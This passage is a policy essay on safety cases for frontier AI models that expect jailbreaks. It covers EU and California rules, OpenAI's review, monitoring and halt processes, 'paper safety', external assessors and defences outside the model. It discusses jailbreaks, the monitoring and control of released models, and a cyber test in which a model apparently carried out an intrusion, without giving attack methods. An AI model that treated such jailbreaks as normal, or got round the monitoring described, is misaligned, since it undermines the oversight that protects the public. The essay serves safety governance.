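European rules already cover part of this. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. The Code's safety chapter calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed. They must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation, which amounts to a list of defeaters.

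The code sets no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack. Each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, and regulators can challenge it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if new training or integrations increase the risk.

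California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets no minimum resistance to jailbreaks, and developers generally don't have to report a jailbreak that harms nobody.

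SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the wording of a safety claim can have legal consequences. A developer that says its model will never help with biological weapons, while knowing that every current model has jailbreaks, would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. A dated record of what its testers found would be much easier to defend.

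OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match both sets of rules. It says only that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment as well as before. The triggers in the rewritten toy case would be a firmer commitment.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has started to use safety cases internally. In September 2026, it proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. They mainly concern what a model might do during training, so they don't settle whether a customer's jailbreak makes a released model unsafe.

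By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of a wider process. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During research, the main protection is isolating the model from the internet. During use by staff, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it adds protections against misuse by the public.

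The same process includes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. That is fast, but it doesn't include the time before someone gives the order, which would matter far more for a jailbreak that the monitoring has missed. A release safety case would need measurements of that delay, the effort needed to jailbreak the model, and the harm expected if both the safeguards and the response fail.

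### Whether such claims excuse unsafe releases

A safety case that expects jailbreaks could become an excuse for weak safeguards. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A developer could write that jailbreaks are normal, describe a response team and release the model as it had already planned to do.

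OpenAI's releases in 2026 show why this worry is reasonable. In July the company could point to important things GPT-5.6 could not do. By September Astra could do some of them, and the company again concluded that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. The second decision was not automatic, because in the meantime the company had strengthened its safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But a developer that moves to a weaker claim whenever a stronger one fails may never have to decide against a release.

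A stricter policy would be to release only models that are acceptable with every safeguard removed. It would have allowed gpt-oss and kept Astra from the public. It would also have denied many legitimate users a better model, possibly for only about six months before open-weight models caught up. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders would do with those months and on how much damage Astra's safeguards fail to prevent. The stricter policy is much easier to justify for a capability that could help kill a million people than for one that mainly helps criminals steal money.

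For releases that do depend on safeguards, the best protection against safety that exists only on paper is to have someone other than the developer check the triggers. In November OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could answer much of the objection if the assessors can see the private Safeguards Report and publish a disagreement with it.

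### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers often look for safety in the wrong place. A model receives only the request, while the harm depends on what someone does with the answer. A phishing email may contain only ordinary business language and a link to a malicious site, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse a lot of normal office work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and browsers.

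OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window" and calls for investment in secure software and stronger public institutions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results.

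Unlike refusals and classifiers, defences of this kind work against attackers who use secret jailbreaks or open-weight models. They might also have changed the result of the Zero Energy test, since an alert security team could have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The institute could measure this by repeating the test with defenders present.

Defences outside the model take time to build, and the organisations that most need them often have the least money. A hospital that depends on ten-year-old software can't replace it before the next model comes out. Biological threats are harder still to defend against. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but a new vaccine takes months even in an emergency. Safeguards on the model are worth having while this work goes on, even if they only delay some attackers.

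A developer can include outside defences in its safety case, but only those that already exist. If its estimate of harm assumes that most companies install security fixes within a week, it should measure how many do, and treat a much lower figure as a reason to restrict the model.
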